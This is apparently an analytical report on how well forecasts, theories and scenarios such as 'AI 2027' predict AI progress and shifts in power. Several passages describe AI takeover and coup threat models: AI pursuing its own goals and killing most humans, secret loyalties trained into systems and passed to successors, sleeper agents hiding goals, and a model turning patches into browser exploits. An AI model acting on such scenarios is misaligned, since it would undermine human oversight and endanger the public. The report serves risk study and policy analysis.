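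The cause of the break also matters more for forecasting than the break itself, and that cause is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the rapid fall is a one-off, and the loss should soon go back to falling at roughly its old rate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, which would keep the loss falling fast. The loss would fall by 0.156 over 2027 at the new rate, compared with 0.022 at the old rate. The data cannot yet settle this, because they include only a handful of models since February, all from one company.

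It also matters whose trend a forecaster extends. nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's progress on ECI became roughly twice as fast in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. A forecaster who looked only at the industry's best score in each period might see two separate accelerations, when each company may have sped up once, by adopting the same technique at different times.

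Trend extrapolation is therefore less simple than it sounds. The forecaster has to choose the measure, the period and the group, and in AI those choices have changed the answer several times over. To justify them, the forecaster needs at least a rough theory of what causes progress.

### Few questions about power

These tournaments compare people's forecasts with those of simple rules. They do not test selectorate theory, offense–defense theory or power transition theory, because no one used those theories to produce the forecasts. For example, a rule that predicts "no change" may beat most people at forecasting the price of hydrogen, but that is not evidence about whether rising powers start wars.

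Few of the questions concern the distribution of power. Among the older ones, those on borders and nuclear weapons come closest. Among the newer ones, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers technology companies' valuations and the building of large data centres, which bear on how much power the leading AI firms will have. Some questions from the 2022 tournament that close in 2030 cover the share of American output that comes from software and the share of people in work in rich countries. None of these questions is about how many supporters a ruler needs or whether one state could coerce another.

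*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that indicate the long-run outcome. The same problems apply to forecasting lasting shifts in power between states.

Governments often want to know what would change a risk, but a base rate doesn't show this. The political scientist Paul Poast raised this point about the 25-year study. Knowing the probability that Iran will openly acquire nuclear weapons is less useful to a policymaker than knowing how much it would rise or fall if the United States eased its sanctions or threatened to attack. A theory of why states build weapons is at least an attempt to answer that question. Tournaments could test the answers by asking for forecasts under each policy, but they could score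 only the forecasts for the policy the government chose.

Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought design tournaments together. Each side would state its probabilities in advance and say how much each possible result would change its mind.

Suppose that power transition theorists gave a 20% chance of war between a rising state and a dominant one within ten years, and that the base rate among nuclear-armed rivals was 3%. Someone who thought both views equally likely to be right should raise the theory's probability to 87% if war broke out, but lower it only to 45% if the ten years passed peacefully. It would take about 15 independent rivalries, all peaceful, to lower it to 5%, and the United States and China are only one rivalry.

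## How accurate have detailed scenarios been?

Most published scenarios don't include probabilities, so researchers cannot score them the way they score tournament forecasts. The evidence on their accuracy comes from experiments on how detail affects judgment, reviews of old scenarios, and the unusually thorough grading of *AI 2027*, a story about AI published in April 2025.

### How people write scenarios

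Herman Kahn turned scenarios into a working method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so Kahn had no past cases to count. He instead wrote out how a crisis might escalate, one decision at a time, and looked for points at which a government would be unprepared. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener used the "trend continues" rule to write a "surprise-free" future, then wrote variations on it.

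In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's planning team at Shell separated what was already bound to happen from what was uncertain. Wack compared this to seeing heavy rain at the head of the Ganges and knowing that a flood would reach the cities downstream days later. Several oil-producing countries had small populations and could not usefully spend much more money, so they had little reason to keep raising output as demand grew. Wack's team therefore warned Shell's managers of a price shock before the 1973 oil crisis. This is the most famous success of scenario planning. It began with a structural argument about a few features of the oil market, and the scenarios helped managers take that argument seriously.

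Peter Schwartz, who succeeded Wack at Shell, popularised a simpler method, the two-axis grid. Planners choose the two uncertainties that matter most and combine two outcomes of each to get four scenarios. For AI compute, one axis might be whether export controls last, and the other whether the best models keep needing larger data centres. The four scenarios cover almost every outcome, so one will usually look right afterwards. That match tests the planners' foresight only if they said beforehand how likely each scenario was.

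A single-path narrative such as *AI 2027* describes one future, often month by month. Of these forms, it is the most likely to be wrong in its details and the easiest to check.

### How detail changes people's estimates

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested how added detail changes estimates, using 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the combination. The combination cannot be more likely, because a suspension could also happen without an invasion, yet the average estimate for it was more than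 three times as high.

Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Those asked only about the suspension may have overlooked the danger in Poland, which the longer question pointed out. Detail can therefore help people find risks even when it distorts their estimates of them. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warn that relying on them to estimate probabilities "can be highly misleading".

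They also point out that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. A writer can easily describe a leading AI company extending its lead one stage at a time. But the company might also lose its lead through a lawsuit, a theft, a failed product, the departure of key staff or a rival's discovery. Each may be improbable, and nobody writes a story about all of them, but together they could be as likely as continued success.

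Tetlock found a similar problem when experts worked through several possible futures for a country. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a future made it seem more likely, especially if it involved change. As a result, the experts' probabilities for futures that could not all happen added up to well over 100%, and the excess was larger when the scenarios were more detailed.

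Suppose an expert gives a country a 70% chance of staying united and a 30% chance of breaking up. The expert then imagines three separate ways the country could break up, finds each fairly plausible, and gives each 20%. Together with the 70% for staying united, the total is now 130%. Scaling everything back to 100% leaves a 46% chance of a break-up, so the estimate has risen by about half even though the expert has learned nothing new about the country. If 30% was right, the expert's expected Brier score gets worse by about 0.026.

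The scenario exercises affected foxes, who draw on many theories, more than hedgehogs. When Tetlock showed the forecasters that their probabilities were inconsistent, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise. Limited evidence suggests that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially those of foxes.

The Good Judgment Project later taught some of its volunteers to build scenarios while avoiding these errors, and trained others in probability, teaching them to use reference classes and average several estimates. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but the probability training helped more.

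### The record before AI 2027

The US National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the country's intelligence agencies, has published a *Global Trends* report about every four years since 1997. The reports look up to 20 years ahead, and most include several fictional scenarios. One scenario in the 2017 edition has a pandemic in 2023 that sharply reduces travel and slows world trade. Covid-19 did both in 2020. The 2008 edition described a new respiratory disease emerging somewhere like China or Southeast Asia, where many people live close to animals.

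These passages look impressive now, but the reports gave no probabilities, and epidemiologists had been warning of a pandemic for decades. Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock reviewed the series for *Foreign Policy* in 2012 and argued that the reports tended to project the conventional wisdom of their time 15 or 20 years ahead, in wording too vague to score.

Kahn's claims are easier to check. *The Year 2000* lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. About 80% of those in computing and communications arrived on time, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Kahn's forecasts about power were less accurate. In 1970 he argued that Japan could well have the world's largest economy by around 2000, but its output then was about half that of the United States.

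Few other scenarios have been scored. The reviewer at Open Philanthropy found no sign that the creators or funders of even the best-known long-range studies had ever gone back to check them. The foundation then funded a new study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but that study was also hard to learn from.

### What AI 2027 set out to do

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to make *AI 2027* as concrete and quantitative as possible, and said their goal was predictive accuracy. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. The team wrote the story one period at a time up to its ending, then threw it away and started again.

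In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. Its AI comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027, and China steals the model. By the end of that year, AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A committee of officials and executives then must decide whether to slow down. In the ending where the race continues, AI systems with their own goals kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company switches to a safer design and humans survive.

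The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Co-author Scott Alexander's post *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, says that Kokotajlo's median for the rapid takeoff in AI capabilities had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The other authors' medians were later still, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The story takes 33 months to reach superintelligence, so if events took a year longer, they would be moving at about 73% of its pace. Any grading of the story should therefore account for the authors' expectation that events would fall somewhat behind it.

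They also included events they thought unlikely. Eli Lifland, another co-author, explained why in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. If each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, the most likely version of any month has none. But the chance of at least one in two years is 52%, so a story built only from the most likely months would be unrealistically quiet. Lifland and his co-authors tried to give their best guess on the main points, such as when AI automates research and how far the government gets involved, and filled in the rest. For example, they gave only about a 10–20% chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the story.

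### The February 2026 grading

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the authors compared the story with events up to the end of 2025. They estimated that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. These are some of the individual results:

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
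|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best SWE-bench score was 72% when the story began, so a forecast of no change would have been off by 2.5 percentage points, while the story was off by 10.5. The story also missed how narrow the lead among American companies would be, which matters more to anyone using it to think about power. A company with a lead of a few months can pause briefly for safety work without losing its position, but one with no lead may fall behind.

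To get the overall figure, the authors gave each quantity a pace, where 1 means it is keeping to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. Seven of the 15 scores were about compute. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gives 58–66%, because they did not want compute to count for almost half of the result. They were more uncertain about what a given amount of compute would achieve than about how much there would be.

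Averaging by prediction and averaging by category can give different results. Suppose, as an invented example, that all seven compute predictions were exactly on pace and the other eight, two in each of four categories, were at 55% of the predicted pace. The average of the 15 predictions would be 76%, and the average of the five categories would be 64%.

The choice also changes the forecast. The story's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33, and dividing those periods by the pace gives new dates:

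| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The authors expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they pushed their own estimate back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

An error in a published graph affected one of the scores. Coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace the authors had calculated with their forecasting model in April 2025. But the graph they published at the time mistakenly showed a faster pace, and actual growth was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. Readers in 2025 had only the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer score for the published forecast, while 1.04 is more informative about the model behind it.

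### Was progress only 17% of what they expected?

The lowest score, 17%, was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' own AI research. An outside reviewer on the blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had overestimated uplift at the starting point, but that later gains were similar to what they had expected.

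Suppose forecasters think AI already speeds up research by 10% and predict 30% by the end of the year, but the speed-up actually starts at zero and reaches 13%. It has risen by 3 of the predicted 20 points (15%) if measured from the level they assumed, or by 13 of the 20 (65%) if measured from the true starting level. The 65% figure is a better guide to the rate of change, but being wrong about the present is also a forecasting error, and it delays every later date in the scenario.

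The review also argued that people who expect an explosion in AI capabilities and those who expect slower change mostly agree about what will happen before AI reaches roughly human level. One reader described *AI 2027* as two stories, one of fairly normal progress until early 2027 and one of a huge jump after that. On this view, the scenario's accuracy for 2025 is weak evidence about whether the jump will happen. Lifland agreed there might be no single decisive sign but thought careful measurement could distinguish the two views earlier.

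Early evidence that a scenario is on pace can be weak, as forecasts of AI time horizons show. The path that looked on pace at the end of 2025 implied that by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, 80% of the time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported in October that a forecast of six hours seemed on track. If that forecast is right, the scenario's path was about 20 times too high, and the three hours that most forecasters on the LEAP panel expected was half the correct figure.

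A curve that keeps getting steeper can look much like a steady trend at first, but once it is steep, a delay of a few months produces a huge gap. The same data can therefore be described as reaching 75% of the predicted pace or as falling short by a factor of 20.

### The grades and forecasts later in 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. This estimate isn't directly comparable with February's because the project had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly been on pace. It also left out the compute budget of China's leading company for lack of data.

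They judged the story's section on early 2026, about AI automating coding, to be very accurate, but called the section on the middle of the year "more of a miss". In the story, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects and makes acquiring compute a high priority, and they saw no sign that this had happened. They thought the story was roughly right that China's best models were about six months behind and that China had 12% of the world's AI compute. The leading American companies had not reached the level of security described in the story. The worst quantitative result was for public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

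Todd, an outside forecaster, considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate AI forecasts of the period, and notes that even its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd puts the overall accuracy of *AI 2027* at 70–90%, but that figure comes from its own authors.

The authors also kept changing their own forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The table shows how his forecasts changed, though the milestones are not all the same:

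| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Rapid takeoff in AI capabilities | Median 2027 |
| April 2025 | Rapid takeoff in AI capabilities | Median 2028 |
| February 2026 | Full coding automation | Median 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Full coding automation | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

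The November change followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* had projected for five months later. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

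Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their formal model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. The story was much closer on this point than the model. This is only one comparison, and it relies on a METR estimate with a very wide range. At the low end, AI's contribution would be much smaller than 1.7.

These newer forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies do slow it and the milestone comes late, the forecasts will not count as wrong, so they are harder to score than the original story.

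### Two earlier AI scenarios

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In a note introducing *AI 2027*, he recalls that he meant to continue the story until AI matched humans, but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. The story anticipated chatbots, models that reason step by step, heavy spending on compute to run models, and American export controls on AI chips. It also described AI propaganda becoming very effective, but Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that it has been less effective than he feared. The AI Futures Project says the scenario has "held up well".

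That is a fair description of the 2021 scenario's account of the technology. But people remember the scenario partly because it was accurate, and nobody has counted the scenarios from that year that were inaccurate. *AI 2027* avoids this problem because it became famous before anyone could know how accurate it was.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The essay argues from trends more than it tells a story, but it includes dated claims:

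| Claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outpaces many college graduates by 2025–26 | On track. GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals on about 83% of tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work |
| Investment heads towards trillion-dollar computing clusters | Spending has grown faster than the essay projected |
| AI revenue reaches about $100 billion a year by 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic together passed this by July, but neither had alone |
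| Freely downloadable models fall behind as companies guard their methods | Wrong so far. The best are roughly three to six months behind |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Not yet due |
| The US government starts its own project to build human-level AI by 2027–28 | Not yet due |

Aschenbrenner argued in the essay that the United States should protect its AI secrets so that its lead in compute would become a lasting advantage. If rivals can download a model almost as good a few months later, secrecy preserves that advantage only for those months.

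Across the three works, predictions about technology and money have mostly been more accurate than those about how governments, rivals and the public would respond, though the export controls predicted in 2021 are an exception. Similarly, Albright found that Kahn's forecasts were best in computing. Three works by two lead authors are a very small sample, and several of the political predictions are not due yet.

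### Do the authors grade themselves too kindly?

The AI Futures Project has been fairly strict about numbers. In February it chose the less flattering of two averages but published both, disclosed the error in its graph, and kept a 17% score that it thought was arguably unfair.

The qualitative grades are more generous. One reader of the AI Futures Project's grading asked how the predictions about Agent-1, OpenBrain's fictional model, could be mostly right when no real model had the time horizon shown for Agent-1 on the project's graph. Another noted that the story never defines how "frequently" companies update their models. The project also counted the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons as on track because Anthropic had tightened its safeguards, but a reader pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for them.

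Some predictions were also easy. The description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when the scenario was published, as its writers admit. Suppose a grader marks eight of ten predictions correct, but six of those only required that nothing change. A forecast of "no change" would get only those six right. The scenario would have got two of the other four right, so its skill measured against "no change" would be 50%, although its raw accuracy would be 80%.

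*AI 2027* has also benefited from the period being graded, because rapid progress in AI since 2025 has favoured the fastest forecasts. It would need to do well when progress was slower than expected before its accuracy could count as strong evidence for its method.

### The authors' case for detail

AI Futures Project's *Our first project* says the whole point was to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions such as "doom or utopia". Lifland told AXRP that a concrete story lets critics say exactly which event they think would not happen. Writing one can also expose gaps in the writers' own thinking. The AI Futures Project tried to write a good ending in which humanity took longer than a few months to make AI safe, but could not find a realistic path through the international politics. A forecaster who had only assigned a probability to "a successful pause" might never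 have noticed this difficulty.

The misses described above support this argument. The prediction about China's government in mid-2026 is easy to identify as wrong because it specified what the government would do and when. Vaguer forecasts of an intensifying race between the United States and China could be equally wrong, but no one could prove it. Readers who find the scenario vivid may still trust it too much, as the forecasters in Istanbul did. Its most important predictions, that AI will automate coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year, have yet to be tested.

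## What do the theories and the scenarios say about AI and power, and what has happened so far?

Most of the shifts in power that people expect from AI have not happened, so nobody can score forecasts of them yet. But we can work out what each theory predicts and check the dated claims in scenarios against events up to December 2026. The table applies each theory to AI.

| Theory | Main variable | What AI might do to it | What an observer would see |
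|---|---|---|---|
| Selectorate theory | Size of the winning coalition (W) | Shrink it, by replacing soldiers, officials and taxpayers | Rulers spend less on public goods and keep more for themselves |
| Offense–defense theory | Cost of attack relative to defense | Change which side gains more from better tools | Successful attacks become more or less common |
| Power transition theory | The challenger's power relative to the dominant state's | Speed up or reverse China's catch-up | China's economy grows faster or slower than America's |

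### Ruling with fewer people

Even a dictator needs people to fight, run ministries and put down revolts, and those people can refuse or change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator would no longer need them if obedient AI could carry out the main functions of the state. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition would shrink.

The earlier square-root example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a ruler with a selectorate of 100,000 needs 1,000 supporters, and automation cuts that number to 10. In the model, spending on public goods falls from about 77% of revenue to 2.5%, and the share the ruler can keep rises from 16% to 73%. The exact figures depend on invented prices, but the direction of the changes follows from the theory. Real rulers may not follow the theory closely, since W alone was a poor guide to the two Koreas.

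In a democracy, the voting rules determine W, so replacing clerks and soldiers with machines does not reduce it. W shrinks only if someone uses the machines to override those rules. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, explains how a few people could do this even in an established democracy. The head of an institution could staff it with AI systems that obey only that person. An AI company's leaders could build a secret loyalty into their systems, which could pass it on when they help build the next generation. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into military robots.

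Coups usually need many people to obey and keep quiet. Suppose an illegal plan needs 500 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.7%, compared with about 82% if the plan needs only 20 people. The real difference is probably smaller, because people watch each other and tend to obey or refuse together, but replacing people with AI still leaves fewer who might talk. Forethought adds that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a plotter would not need to automate the whole army.

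All of this assumes AI far more capable than today's, and the first two routes also require governments or armies to put it in charge of important work. Researchers have built small "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide a goal until they can act on it, but nobody has shown that one could get through military testing.

Secret loyalties also expose a gap in selectorate theory, which counts the people whose support a ruler needs. If an army ran on one company's AI, whoever trained that AI could become essential to the ruler without holding any office. A president who replaced 1,000 officers with that company's software might come to depend on one very powerful supporter instead of 1,000 weak ones. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

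### The intelligence curse

Citizens could also lose influence without a coup. The "gradual disempowerment" argument is that machines could outcompete people in work, decision-making and even companionship until people have little say in how society runs, even if nobody plans to seize power. The "intelligence curse" argument is that a government that earns most of its money from AI, as oil states do from oil, has less reason to invest in its people.

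Suppose a government spends $100 on schools, which raises output by $400, and it taxes the extra output at 30%. It gets $120 back, so even a government that cares only about revenue would fund the schools. If AI does most of the work and the same schools raise output by only $100, the government gets back $30. It will then fund schools only if its supporters want them.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, takes its evidence from oil states. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Oman is one of the best counterexamples. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had had the same ruler for decades. From 1971 to 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from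 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. If so, how rulers treat citizens depends on whether citizens can still threaten them, as well as on where the money comes from. Cheap AI surveillance and armed drones might remove that threat, and then Equatorial Guinea would be the better guide to the future.

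Institutions also made a difference. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This supports the case in *Position* for passing an AI tax early, before governments lose the incentive. But the tax would also make the government depend more on AI for its income, so citizens' protection would depend on their power to decide how the government spends the money.

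One way to watch for the curse is to track the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. In 2022, taxes on all companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 75% in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway. If AI companies' share rose towards these levels, governments' incentives would have changed, though Norway shows that citizens need not suffer.

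### Would institutions hold?

*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers ever agreed to share power. One reason was that they needed large armies of willing citizens to fight wars, and most European laws on universal suffrage came around the time of major wars. Employers also needed educated workers, who gained bargaining power. The paper concludes that automating work, and the inequality that might follow, threatens democracy more than automating armies does. Forethought puts more weight on armies, perhaps because it studies sudden seizures of power rather than slow decline.

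Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This fits poorly with Eibl and Hertog's account of Oman, although a ruler might respond to the threat of revolt by providing clinics instead of the vote.

Boix (*AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, 2021) is more hopeful about rich democracies. If AI leaves many voters worse off, politicians can win elections by promising to help them, so elections can "re-equilibrate" the system. Boix thinks poorer countries are at more risk because companies that no longer need cheap labour may move their factories back to rich countries, which would take away the growth that helps democracies survive. In the decades after the Second World War, 75% of the richest fifth of countries were democracies, compared with 9% of the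 poorest two-fifths.

Boix's remedy works only while elections still decide who governs, and a coup of the kind Forethought describes would end that. They disagree about whether elections can survive after citizens lose their economic and military importance. History cannot settle this, because the rich countries in Boix's figures also needed their citizens as workers, and often as soldiers.

Another reply is that people will still legally own the AI and can replace it if it serves them badly. The essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* rejects this reply. In the comments, one reader notes that only 7% of American tax returns include rental income, and that most of those people could not live on it. So even if property rights hold, they may mainly protect people who already own a great deal. Boix adds that high costs of entering the AI industry would leave ownership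 in a few hands.

### Who gains from AI in cyber operations?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, better tools for both sides help attackers at first and defenders later, if most fixes reach users in time.

A test from October 2026 suggests that late fixes do more harm than the model assumed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of its research on AI systems anyone can download, reports that one such system, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim.

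In the model, an attacker has to find each flaw independently. If a published fix reveals the flaw, the attacker can use every flaw whose fix arrives late, as well as those that only the attacker found. With 100 flaws, half of the fixes arriving in time, and the same chance *q* that each side finds any given flaw, the number of usable flaws rises from 100 × *q* × (1 − 0.5*q*) to 100 × *q* × (1.5 − *q*):

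| Chance of finding each flaw (*q*) | Attacker must find the flaw | Late fixes reveal the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 25.5 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 45.5 | 56 |
| 0.9 | 49.5 | 54 |

The attacker gains at every level, but can use the extra flaws only until the update arrives. If an update reaches users 14 days after the fix becomes public, and writing an attack takes a month, the attack is ready too late. If AI cuts that month to a day, users are exposed for 13 days. Faster updates would remove most of this advantage, and defenders might use AI to write and test them. Epoch AI's test shows a new opportunity for attackers, but it covered one browser and only the attacker's side, so it doesn't show which side gains overall.

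Defenders also have some time to prepare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) implies that companies with access to the best closed models have about half a year to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model with similar cyber skills. How much that helps will depend on how many of those companies use the time.

### Will AI help China catch up?

Power transition theory depends on the ratio between the two countries' power, and AI could move it either way. The United States has most of the world's AI compute and the leading AI companies, which might help its economy grow faster. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that leading in invention matters less than diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United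 States spread new machine-making methods across many industries and became the leading economic power.

Suppose the newest American AI raises the output of firms that use it by 12%, and slightly older Chinese AI raises it by 10%. If 25% of the American economy and 40% of the Chinese economy use AI, American output rises by 3% and Chinese output by 4%, so China gains one percentage point on America despite having worse AI. A one-time gain of that size would hardly matter, but the same gain every year could move the date when China's economy overtakes America's by decades.

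Experts disagree about which country will spread AI faster. For *AI and Geopolitics*, a RAND Corporation paper, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) consulted technologists, policymakers and scholars, who thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major advance in AI but might be better at building existing AI into its workplaces and weapons. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. Even if both sides accept that diffusion matters most, they reach opposite forecasts, so the theory needs good data on adoption to be useful.

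### Where the theories conflict

If AI lets the United States pull far ahead of China, the danger of war should fall, according to power transition theory, because the two powers would be less equal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the danger could rise instead. If China expected the United States to gain an overwhelming military advantage soon, it might use force to stop that while it still could. This would be a preventive war, which Levy thought more plausible than an early attack by a rising challenger.

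Cheap military drones could also spread power more evenly between countries while concentrating it within them. If drones make defense easier, small states become harder to conquer. Selectorate theory predicts the concentration within each country because a ruler who owns enough drones needs fewer soldiers.

The theories also support different policies. Forethought wants AI developers to share powerful AI with several independent groups, so that no small group has it alone. The Firefox test is a reason to be careful about how they share it. Giving courts, legislatures and rival companies supervised access would reduce the risk of a coup without giving every hacker the same tools.

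None of the theories gives a date. Selectorate theory has no measure of how reliable machines must be before a ruler can do without people. In the model of software flaws, the moment when defenders start to gain depends on how quickly both sides' tools improve and how quickly users install updates. Power transition theory takes the ratio of power as given, so a forecaster has to predict economic growth by some other means.

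### The scenarios

The scenarios do give dates, or at least an order of events. In *AI 2027*, power gathers in one American company and then in a small committee. The RAND paper describes four undated futures: American companies stay in charge with little regulation, the US government takes over AI development, three Chinese organisations surprise the world with a breakthrough, or governments and companies form an international consortium.

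*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures with two endings each. The team started with 25 factors, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all others. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team dropped the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers, and grouped the rest. It finished in April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, and says its scenarios are not predictions.

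The table shows what *AI 2027* and the five futures implied for the years up to 2027:

| Scenario | Leading companies | Chinese models | Government control | Chips and investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | One leads its American rivals by 3–9 months | About six months behind in mid-2026 | A committee oversees the leader by late 2027 | China has 12% of AI compute |
| Plateau | Progress stalls by late 2026 | Open models spread widely | Light | Funding for data centres dries up |
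| Big AI | Three neck and neck, two close behind | More than a year behind by early 2027 | US drafts limits on open models | Export controls hold China back |
| Diplomacy | Companies hold back their best systems | No dated claim | A safety scare leads to a pause | No dated claim |
| Arms race | Three American labs join a secret state project in late 2026 | Equal by June 2027, after a theft | Both states run large projects | US tightens controls in 2027 |
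| Take-off | Three American labs lead | One company trails only those three by mid-2026 | Officials join company boards | China subsidises its own chips |

In contrast to these detailed stories, one model of AI geopolitics has a single factor, access to AI capabilities. It assumes that once AI has automated most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead will keep growing. The model has three possible outcomes. A rival may see that it is losing and attack the leader's AI programme, the leader may gain a decisive advantage over everyone, or humans may lose control of the AI. In this model, smaller countries can do little except ally with one of the superpowers and hope that it wins.

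The one-factor model is structural and simple, but unlike power transition theory, it has no long track record. It covers only the case in which AI automates its own development. The model's proponents accept that if progress stops before then, the future becomes much harder to predict, because one factor no longer decides it.

### The lead among the top companies

In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored nearly five points higher than any other company's best model on a combined index from the firm Artificial Analysis (2026). By 17 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of it, at about a third of the cost per task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late October. Another Google model, released in November, ranked third, behind newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

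A lead of nearly five points shrank to one point in about five weeks. The Centre for Future Generations defines a "clear front-runner" as a company with a lead of at least one year, and no company has a lead near that long. These facts fit Big AI and Take-off, in which several companies stay close together, better than *AI 2027*, in which one pulls ahead. Several measures of AI capability have also accelerated, which counts against Plateau, in which progress levels off by late 2026.

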